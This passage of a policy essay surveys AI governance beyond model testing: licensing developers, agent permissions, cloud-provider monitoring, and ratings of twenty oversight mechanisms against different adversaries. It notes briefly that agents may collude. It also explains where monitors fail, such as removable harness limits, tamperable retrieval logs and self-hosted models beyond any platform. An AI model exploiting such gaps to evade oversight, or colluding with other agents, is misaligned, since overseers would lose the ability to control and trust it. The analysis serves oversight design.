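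Some risks come from how a company's models work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose strongest model is a skilled agent but lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons, while a much weaker model has that knowledge. Each model might seem acceptable when tested separately, but the pair could be dangerous. A system like MeMo, in which one model answers another's questions, would be a simple way to connect them.

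They compare AI developers with banks. The law regulates banks partly as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They also reject using dangerous capabilities as the trigger for regulation, because developers would then have a reason not to look for such capabilities.

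A company could try to avoid the spending limit by dividing its research among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few leading AI developers that an attempt would be obvious. A more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. Their rule would not cover the small security firm, even if its harness were the most dangerous system of its kind.

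Goemans and colleagues also support governing organisations, for example through an internal review before a company releases a new harness. They warn that these reviews could become a formality and that licensing could protect established companies from competitors. California's SB 53 already places duties on large companies, but only if they also pass its compute threshold.

The duties could range from public reports to licences and constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, who could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control the organisation, or that its rules would be too strict. The organisation could set standards for its members' harnesses and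 memory stores, but a firm that only builds on other companies' models would probably not be a member.

### Permissions for agents

Agent governance limits what an agent may do and makes its actions traceable. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving agents identification numbers, limiting what they can access, and standardising how they communicate. They also want more tests of several agents together, because agents that behave well separately may work against each other or collude.

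The security firm's harness could have an identification number and permission to scan only systems whose owners had agreed. The agent that searches the laboratory results could have permission to read certain folders but not to send their contents outside the company. The firm, the company or the platform hosting the agent could program these limits into the harness, which would block a forbidden action even if the model attempted it. Someone who runs their own harness can remove the limits and the number, so these measures work best against mistakes and misuse on platforms that enforce them.

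### Checks by cloud providers

Models run on chips, which many users rent from cloud companies. These companies could check who their customers are, look for signs of misuse in what customers send, or watch for unusual patterns of computation.

Identity checks would apply to both the biotechnology company and the security firm, but would reveal little about what either had built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several others. The same paper reports that software can recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy in tests where nobody tried to hide it. Such software would not detect either addition, because both use a model that has already been trained.

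Monitoring how much compute a finished model uses could detect some harnesses. A harness that tries thousands of attacks on a program may use far more inference compute than an ordinary chatbot, though legitimate coding agents also run for hours. The laboratory search would be almost impossible to detect this way, because it adds only a few thousand tokens to each question. The cloud company would have to read the retrieved passages to notice anything dangerous, and the biotechnology company wants to keep those passages secret.

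Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest combining the signals. If an automated classifier flagged a conversation about a dangerous subject just as the customer's use of compute jumped, the provider could inspect a small part of the logs, unless it had verified that the customer did such work legitimately. They acknowledge that privacy law, contracts and cost could prevent this. Inspection would be hardest where customers rent bare chips and run a model themselves, because the provider may have no readable log of the prompts.

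Some platforms already do part of what is proposed. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari reports that when customers use certain advanced models, including Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, Google's cloud service keeps prompts and responses for 60 days, regardless of how long Anthropic would keep them. The paper compares checks on AI customers with the rules that require banks to identify customers and report suspicious payments. Those rules took some thirty years to develop across more than 200 jurisdictions, and they needed international bodies to deal with people who moved money abroad.

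### How many of the tools already exist

Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI while it is in use. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify claims about it, and seven restrict it. The ratings draw on the public documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
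| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or expansion | 2 |
| Requires research and development | Important parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | Only the idea exists | 1 |

The fifteen in the first row have a commercial basis, but a regulator may not be able to rely on them. For example, providers count tokens for billing, but nobody designed those counts to withstand a customer who wants to deceive an inspector.

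A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, where the second rater was more cautious. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 when one-step differences counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they counted as disagreement. With only seven mechanisms, changing one rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13. The check modestly supports the readiness ratings, but it did not cover Ansari's separate ratings of how well each mechanism resists different opponents.

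Those ratings consider twelve kinds of opponent, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, the company that deploys it, a user, and someone who fine-tunes it. The table gives the results for five mechanisms that could apply to a retrieval memory or a harness, all of them in the "currently deployable" group:

| Mechanism | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
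|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging retrieved documents and citations | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Identifying customers and tracing requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Signing tool calls so that changes are detectable | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Setting rules for an agent's actions | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Running tools in an isolated environment | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Retrieval logs are inadequate against every opponent because the model writes the citations itself and none of the four providers protects the record against tampering. And if the biotechnology company runs its own search, the model's provider has no retrieval to log. Signed tool calls are better because a user cannot forge a signature without the provider's key. But in their present form they only let the provider check its own records, and do not give an outside inspector independent proof.

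Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Seventeen are inadequate in that case because the state does not need the platform that would count its tokens, filter its outputs or close its account. The other three, which Ansari rates as partly effective, are signed tool calls, proof from secure hardware of which model is running, and limits on how many requests a customer can send. The rating for request limits seems generous, since a state that runs the model on its own chips sends no requests to a provider.

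Ansari also considers who could best use the mechanisms. Ten could serve as main tools for cloud platforms, seven for a national regulator, five for countries acting under an agreement and one for companies that regulate themselves voluntarily. Platforms score highest because every request to a model they host passes through their systems. The figure for voluntary self-regulation does not apply to the organisation under discussion in Washington, because the government would back its rules.

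### Whether these proposals come too early

Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that their alternatives are premature or unworkable. Reviews inside companies could become a formality, there are too many system builders to supervise, and cloud monitoring faces legal and technical barriers. Governments that tried everything at once could overstretch their few experts and produce a confusing mixture of rules. Goemans and colleagues reply that they do not expect every proposal to work immediately, but want governments and researchers to prepare alternatives now, because nothing would be ready to replace model tests if they waited until those tests had clearly failed. In response to a separate objection, that the base model limits what additions can achieve, they propose keeping model-level rules and adding to them.

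Their reply justifies research and trials more easily than new legal duties. Ansari's ratings show that cloud platforms could start with tools they already have. The case for supervising thousands of builders is weaker. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, although they noted that it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. The espionage campaign later that year was a clear case involving a harness, but a state-sponsored group would not have registered its harness or sent a regulator its test results. Anthropic found the group by monitoring its own service, so the campaign is a stronger argument for better monitoring by providers than for duties on builders.

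For systems that no provider can monitor, Goemans and colleagues recommend making society harder to harm. The US government's AI Action Plan, for example, requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. A supplier can refuse such an order without knowing whether the customer used an AI model, what was attached to the model or where it ran.
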